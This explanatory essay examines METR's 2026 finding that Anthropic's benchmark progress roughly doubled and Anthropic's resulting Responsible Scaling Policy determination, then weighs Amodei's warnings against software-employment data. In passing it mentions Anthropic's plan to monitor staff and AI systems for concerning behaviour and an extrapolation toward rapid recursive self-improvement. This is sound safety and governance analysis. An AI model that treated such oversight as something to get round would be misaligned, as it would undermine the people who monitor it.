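METR published its assessment on 5 November, after a team equivalent to two and a half full-time people had worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. The team interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic didn't pay METR but gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but neither asked for nor got access to the models themselves.

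Most of the team concluded that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks was roughly twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task, such as fixing a bug so that the tests pass, has a clear goal and a result that a program or another model can grade.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. A single benchmark stops being useful when models get nearly everything right, so the index combines many benchmarks of different difficulty into one score. METR found that Anthropic's AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

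The interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only errors in the models' scores, and the estimate also depends on how the index treats difficulty. If one model raises the best score on a test from 80% to 90%, and the next raises it to 95%, the second step is half as large in points. But both models halved the errors, so the steps could also count as equal. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about how difficulty is distributed, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

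The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports that METR gave two possible explanations. Anthropic may have been improving unusually slowly before October 2025, which would exaggerate its later acceleration. For example, if its scores rose by 7 points a year and then by 14, its pace doubled, but if the best models from all companies had been gaining 10 points a year, 14 is only 1.4 times that. Or other developers may have tuned their models more to the benchmarks, making their earlier progress look better than it was. The lower estimate is therefore a serious reason to expect a smaller acceleration, but it doesn't rule out 1.9.

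Anthropic's unreleased models make a lasting change in the rate of progress more likely. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos Preview, and then continued at the old rate. The newer internal models don't fit that pattern. Including them also raised the estimate from about 1.7, in one of Anthropic's system cards, to 1.9.

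### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026, but thought other factors had probably played a large part when it began in late 2025. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation but had no decisive evidence about AI's role, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Anthropic's staff didn't agree on AI's role either.

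Brinsa describes two of the interviews. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up. Both could be right, since new employees who use Claude also run more experiments. This makes it hard to tell how much of the speed-up came from AI and how much from hiring, even for people who can see all the data.

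Greenblatt's formula can be used to estimate roughly how much faster researchers would have to work to explain METR's result. If progress doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone made progress 1.8 times as fast, which would require researchers to work about 4.2 times as fast. If overall progress was only 1.3 times as fast, the same calculation gives about 1.75, close to Greenblatt's guess in April. If it was 3 times as fast, the calculation gives about 9. METR's range is therefore consistent with anything from a useful set of tools to a radical change in how research gets done.

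Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, thinks the gain must be higher still. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) first reasons much as Greenblatt does and gets a labour speed-up of about 4 to 9 times. Cotra then adds that each improvement is harder to find than the last. Faster researchers use up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to help them more and more just to maintain the new pace. Accounting for this raises the estimate to perhaps 10 times. This is a good reason to go above 4.2, but the size of the correction depends on how long AI has been driving the acceleration, and METR's doubts about late 2025 suggest it wasn't very long.

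Cotra notes that 10 is close to what Anthropic's staff reported. In informal Slack polls, answered with emoji reactions, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster in October. EconoTimes describes 12 as the highest of the staff estimates, while Brinsa describes it as an average. METR gave these polls little weight, but they are still hard to reconcile with Anthropic's view in April that a doubling of progress would need an uplift of about 40. If METR is right, progress had already roughly doubled when staff were reporting 12.

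People were still directing the research. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's understanding that AI couldn't yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training. This fits Anthropic's automation index, which had no work at the fully autonomous level in August. But researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that AI could make such contributions soon, and METR found no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration.

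Cotra warns that a simple extrapolation, in which better models speed up research and produce still better models, leads to superintelligence within a year. That possibility deserves attention, but the forecast is much less certain than the doubling because it depends on whether the acceleration is itself growing. METR's data are barely enough to distinguish 1.1 from 2.9 over a single year. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't judge how carefully METR ruled them out.

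### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the threshold for automated research is met if a model could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of progress doubles. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that doubling means "as much progress in one year as one would see in two" at the baseline rate.

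The doubling counts only if AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it and continuing the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration. Anthropic has to compare its current pace both with its fastest extended progress without much help from AI and with the pace it would expect now without AI. To meet the threshold, Anthropic can either "observe or expect" such a doubling.

Zinner traces how the company's position changed over a few months:

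| Date in 2026 | Where Anthropic wrote it | Its position |
|---|---|---|
| August | Public Risk Report | Progress had accelerated "by less than a factor of 2" |
| 26 October | Prospectus | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | First amendment | It "may imminently meet" the threshold, and had missed an acceleration before |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | That model hadn't met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
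| 10 November | Second amendment | It had "made a determination that we have met this threshold" |

The last two statements are compatible because the system card is about one model, while the amendment is about the direction of the company's research. Anthropic based its determination on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had seen from current models. Europa Press reported that the earlier statement that used "imminently" was also based on future models.

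Relying on forecasts is reasonable. A model's benchmark scores reflect research done months before, so a company that waits for the scores to confirm a doubling will respond late. But outsiders can't check Anthropic's forecast, because the company didn't specify which models it had in mind, when it expected them or how much it expected them to speed up progress.

It had also come very close to the threshold earlier in the year. METR saw a private version of the August report and found that one of its leading indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. The public phrase "less than a factor of 2" was accurate, but most readers wouldn't have guessed that it meant 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low but said it was plausible that they had already crossed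 the threshold. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they hadn't.

Cotra thinks METR's later findings show that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by early November. Whether it had depends partly on the baseline. Suppose progress ran at 10 points a year until mid-2025, rose to 14 for reasons unrelated to AI, and then reached 20 with AI's help. The final rate is double the original rate but only about 1.4 times the fastest rate without AI. Cotra's reading holds if the period at 14 was too short to count as "extended". Because METR found that other factors contributed in late 2025, the choice of baseline matters, and the public evidence doesn't settle it.

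### The case for doubt

METR's measurements cover tasks that a program or a model can grade, and the hardest parts of research can't be graded this way. Models could be improving twice as fast at fixing bugs but no faster than before at recognising a promising idea. Lorica (2026) raises this limitation in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* but still considers the central finding significant. That seems right, because better performance on gradable tasks is valuable in itself, and a lot of AI research consists of such tasks. But the measurements don't show that the doubling applies to everything a model can do.

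Another objection is that Anthropic built a bigger model. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the jump in scores at Mythos Preview, suggests that Anthropic may have used more computing power than its past trend would predict. If so, progress could slow again once computing power returned to the trend. The same analysis raises the possibility that Anthropic optimises more heavily for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate its scores compared with independent tests.

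METR answers the first point fairly well, since it saw data on training compute and confidently rejected compute as the explanation. The second is harder to dismiss. METR acknowledged that overfitting, in which a model improves on benchmarks without improving at the underlying skills, could have raised its estimate. Nobody outside Anthropic can run fresh tests on the unreleased models, which are the ones that make the acceleration look lasting.

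Revenue offers a check on progress that doesn't depend on benchmark scores, but its recent growth is weak evidence that AI itself has accelerated. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the first part of 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the total would have grown faster as Anthropic's share of it rose, even if neither company's growth had sped up.

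Anthropic also had a lot of money at stake, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR's assessment came out. Tom's Hardware had already noted that Anthropic's June figures were unaudited and came days after it filed to go public. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Investors who believe in that plan would probably pay more for the shares if they heard it was working.

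Anthropic's incentive to impress investors is a good reason to be sceptical of its own statements, but it doesn't explain METR's. METR is funded by donations, controlled its methods and conclusions, and found that Anthropic's public report in August had understated the acceleration. A company trying to impress investors would be unlikely to choose the less impressive wording. Anthropic also has reasons to play down acceleration, because it could alarm regulators and commits the company to more safety work. Anthropic's policy calls for an "eyes on everything" state, in which it records critical development work and uses AI to look for concerning behaviour by both staff and AI systems.

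Mowshowitz reports that METR's researchers hadn't expected substantial acceleration either, and that Greenblatt had expected progress in 2026 to be only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast. The fact that they were convinced carries some weight because they began as doubters.

The redactions are a bigger problem than the motives. METR could share its broad conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check.

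Anthropic's reason for withholding the evidence is plausible. If AI has doubled the pace of research, a description of how would be valuable to competitors and could make the race more dangerous. But withholding it leaves the public relying on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", in METR's words. METR also warned that much of the hidden evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so another group might have settled on 1.4 from the same data.

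### Evidence that would settle more of it

The easiest improvement would be to test Anthropic's forecasts. METR has already seen the company's predictions for a future model. Once that model is released and the predictions are presumably less useful to competitors, METR could publish them alongside the results. If Anthropic had predicted a doubling and got one, its determination of 10 November would seem much more credible.

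A controlled trial would better separate the effect of AI from that of hiring. Anthropic could randomly choose some research teams to work for a month with a model from six months earlier, then count how many of each team's ideas made it into the next training run. This would be a better measure than counting code or experiments, which AI can multiply without making them more useful. METR's experience with developers who refused to work without AI suggests that staff would object, though an older model is easier to accept than none. The trial would also slow some of Anthropic's research, but the chief executive might accept that, having called in September for the whole industry to slow down.

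Outside researchers could test whether the acceleration extends to less well-defined work by giving each new model the same open-ended projects and having experts grade the results without knowing which model produced them. This would be slow, and the experts would often disagree. But it would test skills that benchmarks don't measure, and Anthropic wouldn't have to reveal how it trains its models.

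Some of the remaining evidence, such as how Anthropic divides its computing power between experiments and training, will be too sensitive to publish. Anthropic could still show those figures to government officials or to a second group of auditors. A second group with the same access as METR would be especially useful, because it could make its own estimate before learning METR's. Mowshowitz goes further and supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena the company.

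## Software jobs: Amodei's warnings and the employment data

Dario Amodei has warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs. He has also said that a company whose code is 90% AI-written may need as many software engineers as before. Both statements can be true if engineers stay in demand until AI can do their whole job. By late 2026, Anthropic and other employers were hiring a smaller share of young people for some of the jobs most exposed to AI, but software employment hadn't collapsed.

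### What Amodei has said about jobs

At the March 2025 event where he made his 90% prediction, Amodei said AI would make programmers more productive while they still had some pieces of the work to do, but that these would eventually "get picked off by AI systems" (Fore 2025, *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*). He gave no date for when this would happen.

Two months later he gave dates, telling the news site Axios that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years, or between May 2026 and May 2030. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) traces this warning and several later ones. The Axios warning covered office work in general, but The Hans India's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says Claude Now Writes 90% of Code* later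 described it as a warning about entry-level "tech jobs", a much narrower claim.

Amodei sounded more relaxed that October, when he told Marc Benioff that if Claude writes 90% of the code, "you need just as many software engineers. You might need more", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. He said engineers could edit code, write the hardest 10% or supervise a group of AI models, and would be "10 times more productive".

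Fortune (2026) reports that Amodei said at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026 that we might be "six to 12 months away" from a model doing most or all of what software engineers do. That would be between July 2026 and January 2027. In an essay the same month, he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans" and warned that it could create a lasting underclass of people with no work or very low wages.

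By May Amodei was stressing the benefits again, saying that if AI does 90% of a job, the other "10% kind of expands to be 100% of what people do". In June he argued that large and lasting job losses might be "an intrinsic property of the technology", and called for wage insurance and a universal basic income. Anthropic (2026) was more cautious in the economic policy framework it published that month, writing that AI "may become a general substitute for human labor" if its capabilities keep advancing.

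Puri (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years*, reported on 25 November that Amodei thought AI could replace some entry-level office jobs within five years. That period ends in 2030 if he was repeating his May 2025 warning, or in late 2031 if he was making a new forecast. In December he said the risk to jobs could limit how quickly the United States deploys AI, though he opposed a unilateral pause by the American industry, according to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says Employment Risks May Shape U.S. AI Deployment Pace* (2026).

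### The argument behind the warnings

Lichtenberg describes Amodei as softening his position in May and hardening it again in June. His emphasis did change, but most of the statements fit one argument:

1. AI takes over a job piece by piece.
2. While some pieces still need a person, each person gets more done and is worth more to an employer.
3. Software gets cheaper, and customers buy enough extra software to keep the engineers busy.
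4. AI learns to do the last pieces too, and employers no longer need the engineers.
5. The engineers can't easily move to other work, because AI is taking over there as well.

Employment during the transition depends mostly on the third step. In May, Amodei relied on the Jevons paradox, named after a nineteenth-century economist who observed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. Whether the same happens with software depends on how strongly customers respond to lower prices.

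Suppose AI does a fraction *a* of the work on every feature at no cost, and the price of software falls in proportion. Each feature then needs only (1 − *a*) times as much human work. If the price elasticity of demand is *ε*, meaning that a 1% price cut raises sales by about *ε*%, customers buy (1 − *a*)^(−*ε*) times as many features. Multiplying the two gives

engineers needed = (1 − *a*)^(1 − *ε*) × the original number.

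| Elasticity of demand | AI does 50% | AI does 90% | AI does 99% | AI does 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71 | 32 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 115 | 158 | 251 | 0 |

The table shows how many engineers a software industry that started with 100 would need. Every number in the last column is zero, however much software people buy, because no human work is left.

In the bottom row, the number of engineers rises to two and a half times its original level and then falls to zero. So growth in software jobs would be weak evidence against the later steps of Amodei's argument. Only his dated predictions can be clearly refuted, because the rest of his position fits both a rise in jobs (the second step) and a fall (the fourth).

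A real decline would be less sudden. AI costs money to run, companies adopt it at different speeds, and customers eventually have most of the software they want.

Writing 90% of the code is also different from doing 90% of the job. If an engineer spends 16 of her 40 hours coding and AI saves her 90% of that time, she finishes her usual week's work in 25.6 hours. Her employer would need about 56% more software to fill her week. This makes it easier to believe that there will be "just as many software engineers", but harder to believe that they will be "10 times more productive".

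Some evidence supports the third step. Anthropic's staff reported that much of their work with Claude wouldn't have happened otherwise, so people do make more code when it is easier to produce. Fore also reports a different argument from Arvind Krishna, IBM's chief executive, who says that the most productive company gains market share and can then offer more products. That is a good reason for one company to hire, but its new market share comes from competitors, who may need fewer engineers. The total number of engineering jobs rises only if customers buy more software overall.

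More software might not mean more jobs for software engineers. Boris Cherny compares the change to the printing press. Before Gutenberg, only about 10% of Europeans could read, and the wealthy employed scribes to read and write for them. Lichtenberg reports him saying that printing made books about 100 times cheaper and that far more people eventually became literate. But this didn't help the scribes. At Anthropic, according to the Chinese news site ifeng, a salesperson with no programming background used AI to build a dashboard in three or four hours, so the company got more software without creating any work for an engineer.

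The fourth step is the most disputed. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) divides software work into deciding what to build, executing it and delivering the result. It argues that AI compresses execution, but that better models alone won't overcome the obstacles to automating the other two. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, says there is no occupation in the government's O*NET database for which Claude handles every task. He also told Axios that Claude tends to struggle most with the most complex tasks people give it.

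These are good reasons to expect the last pieces to take longer than the first, but weaker reasons to expect people to keep them. Claude already suggests some features for Claude Code and does much of the code review, and both tasks belong to the outer two parts. Amodei points out in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models could hardly program four years earlier and now do most of the programming at the big AI developers. But code is easy to test, so progress on it may be a poor guide to how soon AI can decide what a hospital needs from its records system.

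The fifth step has the least evidence behind it, although it requires the most. If AI replaced only software engineers, they could retrain, as people in shrinking occupations often have. Amodei's warning of a lasting underclass depends on AI becoming a general substitute for labour, which nobody can test with today's systems.

Some people may lose out well before the fourth step. If the remaining work is mostly deciding and checking, employers will want people who already have good judgement. The number of engineers could then hold steady while beginners struggled to get hired. Anthropic's own hiring has moved in that direction.

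### Anthropic's study of its own workforce

Wilmers and colleagues, whose study appeared on 16 October 2026, used Anthropic's employment records, logs of AI use, surveys, calendars and interviewers' scorecards for job applicants. They also interviewed 17 employees, according to PyTorchKR. The researchers didn't release their data, so outsiders can't repeat the analysis.

| Junior employees as a share of | Early 2025 | Mid-2026 |
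|---|---|---|
| Technical hires | 27% | 9% |
| Technical staff | 21% | 14% |

It is easy to read these figures as meaning that Anthropic got rid of its junior engineers. But the company "has tripled in size in the last year", according to the passages in Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026), and technical staff fell only from 61% to 56% of the total. Combining the figures gives

3 × (56 / 61) × (14 / 21) ≈ 1.8.

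Anthropic probably had about 80% more junior technical staff than before, though this estimate is rough because the figures don't all cover the same period. The change in junior hiring is less clear. With juniors making up 9% of technical hires instead of 27%, the company would have to make three times as many technical hires to take on the same number of juniors. Technical hiring did grow, but Wilmers and colleagues don't seem to say by how much.

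The evidence that AI caused the shift is fairly good. In non-technical departments, where people use Claude less for their core work, juniors still made up about a quarter of both hires and staff. Advertised junior technical positions fell especially sharply after December 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. In January, managers started discussing lower demand for juniors, and by April the engineering and research teams had made hiring them a lower priority. When asked about AI's effect on their own recruitment, roughly one in three managers of machine-learning teams said it had led them to hire fewer people, as did about one in five who managed software teams.

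Those answers came from managers who knew their company's product was supposed to have this effect. Anthropic was also becoming richer and better known, which probably made it easier to recruit experienced engineers, especially after layoffs elsewhere. That would lower the junior share of technical hires even if Claude couldn't program. But easier recruiting explains the managers' answers less well, and it doesn't explain why the change sped up so soon after a stronger model came out.

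The study's figures on agents help explain why managers wanted different people. By August, agents in interactive sessions were working six hours for every hour employees worked across the company, and 19 hours in the research organisation. The researchers added up the hours of agents running at the same time, left out waits of more than 30 minutes, and assumed that everyone worked a 40-hour week. If staff worked 60 hours a week, the company-wide ratio would be four to one.

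Someone still has to deal with what the agents produce. Reading all of it would take the average non-technical employee half the working week. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, gives the weekly reading time for several departments:

| Department | Hours of reading per week |
|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 |
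| Engineering and research | 424 |

Engineers can't be reading most of this text, because a week has only 168 hours. They have to choose what to read, which takes the kind of judgement that hiring managers now emphasise over technical knowledge. This supports Amodei's claim that people become more valuable while some of the work still needs them. It also suggests why his claim is little comfort to graduates, who have had few chances to develop such judgement.

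Growth also makes Anthropic a poor guide to how displaced workers will fare at other companies. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that when Anthropic's product design team began using AI to write the short texts on the company's website, the team moved on to writing prompts and tests for Claude. In 2026, employees who had been there for at least a year were 50% more likely to change departments in a given month than in 2025. Anthropic is tripling in size and has plenty of other jobs to offer, but an insurer with a constant headcount might have laid the team off.

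Anthropic is evidence that AI can change who a company hires even while the company adds jobs. Its example doesn't show how many jobs there will be across the economy. Wilmers and colleagues acknowledge that protecting current staff does nothing for "those not hired to begin with".

### Software jobs in the wider economy

Live in the Future's *Claude Writes 80% of Anthropic's Code* cites official figures showing 2.37 million Americans working in software development and computer design in May 2026, about 4% below the peak of 2.48 million. The fall is noticeable in a field that had grown for many years, but small compared with how much coding work AI had taken over by then.

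The wider US labour market looked healthy in June, with unemployment at 4.2% and about as many job openings as unemployed people. In July, McCrory wrote that Anthropic's researchers "don’t see significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market". Unemployment hadn't risen more among people whose jobs contain many tasks that Claude automates than among other workers. He didn't expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably over the following year.

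Young people are the main exception. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (2025), the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of young workers had fallen in occupations where AI mainly automates the work, but had grown where AI mainly helps people do it. We would expect this pattern if AI were replacing some beginners, and it is harder to explain by a general slowdown.

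The researchers also tested whether the decline arose because troubled companies happened to employ many young people in exposed jobs. They compared more and less exposed workers at the same company in the same month, and still found a relative decline of about 16% for the young. If higher interest rates made a bank cut every kind of job by 10%, this comparison would show no difference.

The test rules out shocks that affect a whole company, but not ones that mainly affect its software teams. If the bank kept its branch staff but cancelled its software projects, employment among its young developers would fall relative to that of their branch colleagues, and the comparison would wrongly suggest an AI effect.

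Software companies hired heavily during the pandemic, then faced higher borrowing costs after the US central bank began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. US software job postings on the job site Indeed peaked around the same time and fell steeply through 2023, when AI tools could do little more than complete short pieces of code. Nolan notes that openings for entry-level software engineers have fallen as AI has written more code, but that other factors may be responsible.

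Early AI tools also seem to have saved too little time to explain the whole decline. In a Danish survey that NPR reported in October 2025, software engineers said AI saved them 6.5% of their time, or about two and a half hours in a 40-hour week. Interest rates and over-hiring probably explain most of the decline up to 2024. They less convincingly explain a sudden drop in junior hiring in 2026, especially at fast-growing companies.

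A March 2026 Anthropic study found a similar but weaker effect on young workers. Maxim Massenkoff and McCrory, who later worked on the workforce study, measured "observed exposure", which is based on the tasks people actually use Claude for at work. It is much lower than theoretical exposure, which Anthropic puts at 94% of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations. They found that young people were about 14% less likely to start a job in an exposed occupation than in 2022, though TechInformed reports that this result was only barely statistically significant.

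This is compatible with McCrory's finding that unemployment hadn't risen. A graduate who can't find a programming job may go back to university or keep working at a café. Neither counts as unemployed, because official figures count only people who have no job and are looking for one.

Layoffs that companies blame on AI are poor evidence of its effects. Block, a payments company, announced 4,000 job cuts in February 2026 and said AI had made smaller teams possible. But its workforce had more than tripled during the pandemic, and Futurism reports that former employees blamed over-hiring. Snap cited AI when it cut about 1,000 jobs in April, and said AI was generating 65% of its new code. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that an activist investor had been demanding savings, and that 150 of the cuts were in Snap's augmented reality division, across many kinds of job. If AI-written code had been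 the reason, we would expect the cuts to affect programmers throughout the company.

Since March 2025, New York has asked companies to tick a box on their mass layoff notices if AI was a cause. By late May 2026, one company had ticked it, for 46 of about 25,000 laid-off workers. Companies may have reasons not to tick the box, and the notices don't cover people who were never hired. Still, executives seem much more willing to credit AI when speaking to investors than on an official form.

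People can lose their jobs to AI before it can do the work, because employers act on what they expect it to do. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey of more than 1,000 executives in which 21% had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI, while only 2% had made large cuts because of AI they had put to use. If the technology falls short of expectations, many of the 21% will have to hire again.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics makes separate projections for computer programmers and software developers, two occupations that people often confuse. It expects the number of programmers, who mainly turn other people's designs into code, to fall by 6% between 2024 and 2034. In an earlier projection, it expected the number of software developers, who do more of the design work, to grow by 17% between 2023 and 2033. These figures fit the idea that writing code is losing value faster than deciding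 what to build, but they are weak evidence of how coding agents will affect these jobs because the forecasters relied mostly on older trends.

### What engineers expect

In February, Cherny said that the title "software engineer" would start to disappear and "builder" would replace it, and that this would be "painful for a lot of people", as Fortune (2026) reports. His team already prefers generalists to specialists, because Claude can supply many of the details that specialists used to know. He still thought people had to make sure the code was correct and safe.

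Simon Willison, an independent developer, accepted in October 2025 that AI might write a high percentage of code, but expected the work to need "the same or even more humans". He said an engineer's job is to deliver systems that solve problems, and typing is only part of it. He and Cherny agree on most of what work remains, but differ on whether there will be enough of it and whether the people doing it will still be software engineers.

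Other engineers doubted that AI was helping much. Colton Voege, a software engineer who had founded a start-up, told NPR that AI was good for small, single-use tools, but that he hadn't seen lasting gains in his efficiency. An engineer at Amazon described having to redo a complicated project the old way after a senior colleague's AI tools produced code that didn't work and nobody understood. These interviews predate Claude Opus 4.5, so they are weak evidence of what AI can do now. But they show how easily managers, who decide how many people to hire, can overestimate it.

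Hochstein, a software engineer who writes about complex systems, worries that if no company hires juniors, the supply of senior engineers will eventually run out. Each company still has a reason to leave the training to others, since an engineer it trains can take a job at a competitor. Better models don't remove this worry, though the shortage would matter less if AI acquired senior engineers' judgement within a few years. A company that bets on this and is wrong can't produce an engineer with ten years' experience at short notice.

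### Whether the warnings are advertising

A warning that AI can replace office workers also advertises the product to employers. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) points out that Anthropic benefits from making its technology look revolutionary, because this attracts users and investors. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) says researchers raised similar doubts about the workforce study, which appeared shortly before Anthropic's expected share listing.

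Anthropic's sales pitch overlaps with Amodei's warning. At the conference where he talked about the printing press, Cherny advised companies to compare the price of Claude Code with what an engineer would have cost to do the same work, not with the price of a $20-a-month coding assistant. A customer who believes Amodei's warning will find that comparison more persuasive.

Amodei addressed this charge in a May 2025 interview with Axios, saying that critics who accuse companies like his of hyping the technology should ask themselves what happens if the companies are right. This is a good argument for preparing, since retraining schemes and income support take years to set up. But it is no reason to think the warning is correct, because a company that was exaggerating could say the same thing.

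Amodei's behaviour is some evidence that he believes his warnings. He has called for government programmes that AI companies might have to help pay for, and warnings of mass unemployment invite regulation. Anthropic also let its head of economics publish findings that undercut his claims. A company interested only in publicity would probably have kept its message more consistent. Amodei could still be wrong about the timing, as his predictions have been too early before.

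For Amodei's May 2025 warning to come true in full, US unemployment would have to rise from 4.2% to at least 10% by May 2030, putting roughly 10 million more people out of work. The deadline for his claim about software engineers is January 2027. Whether AI does "most" of their work is hard to measure, but "all" looks very unlikely, because when Anthropic rated its research and development work in August, it found no category that Claude could do without people.
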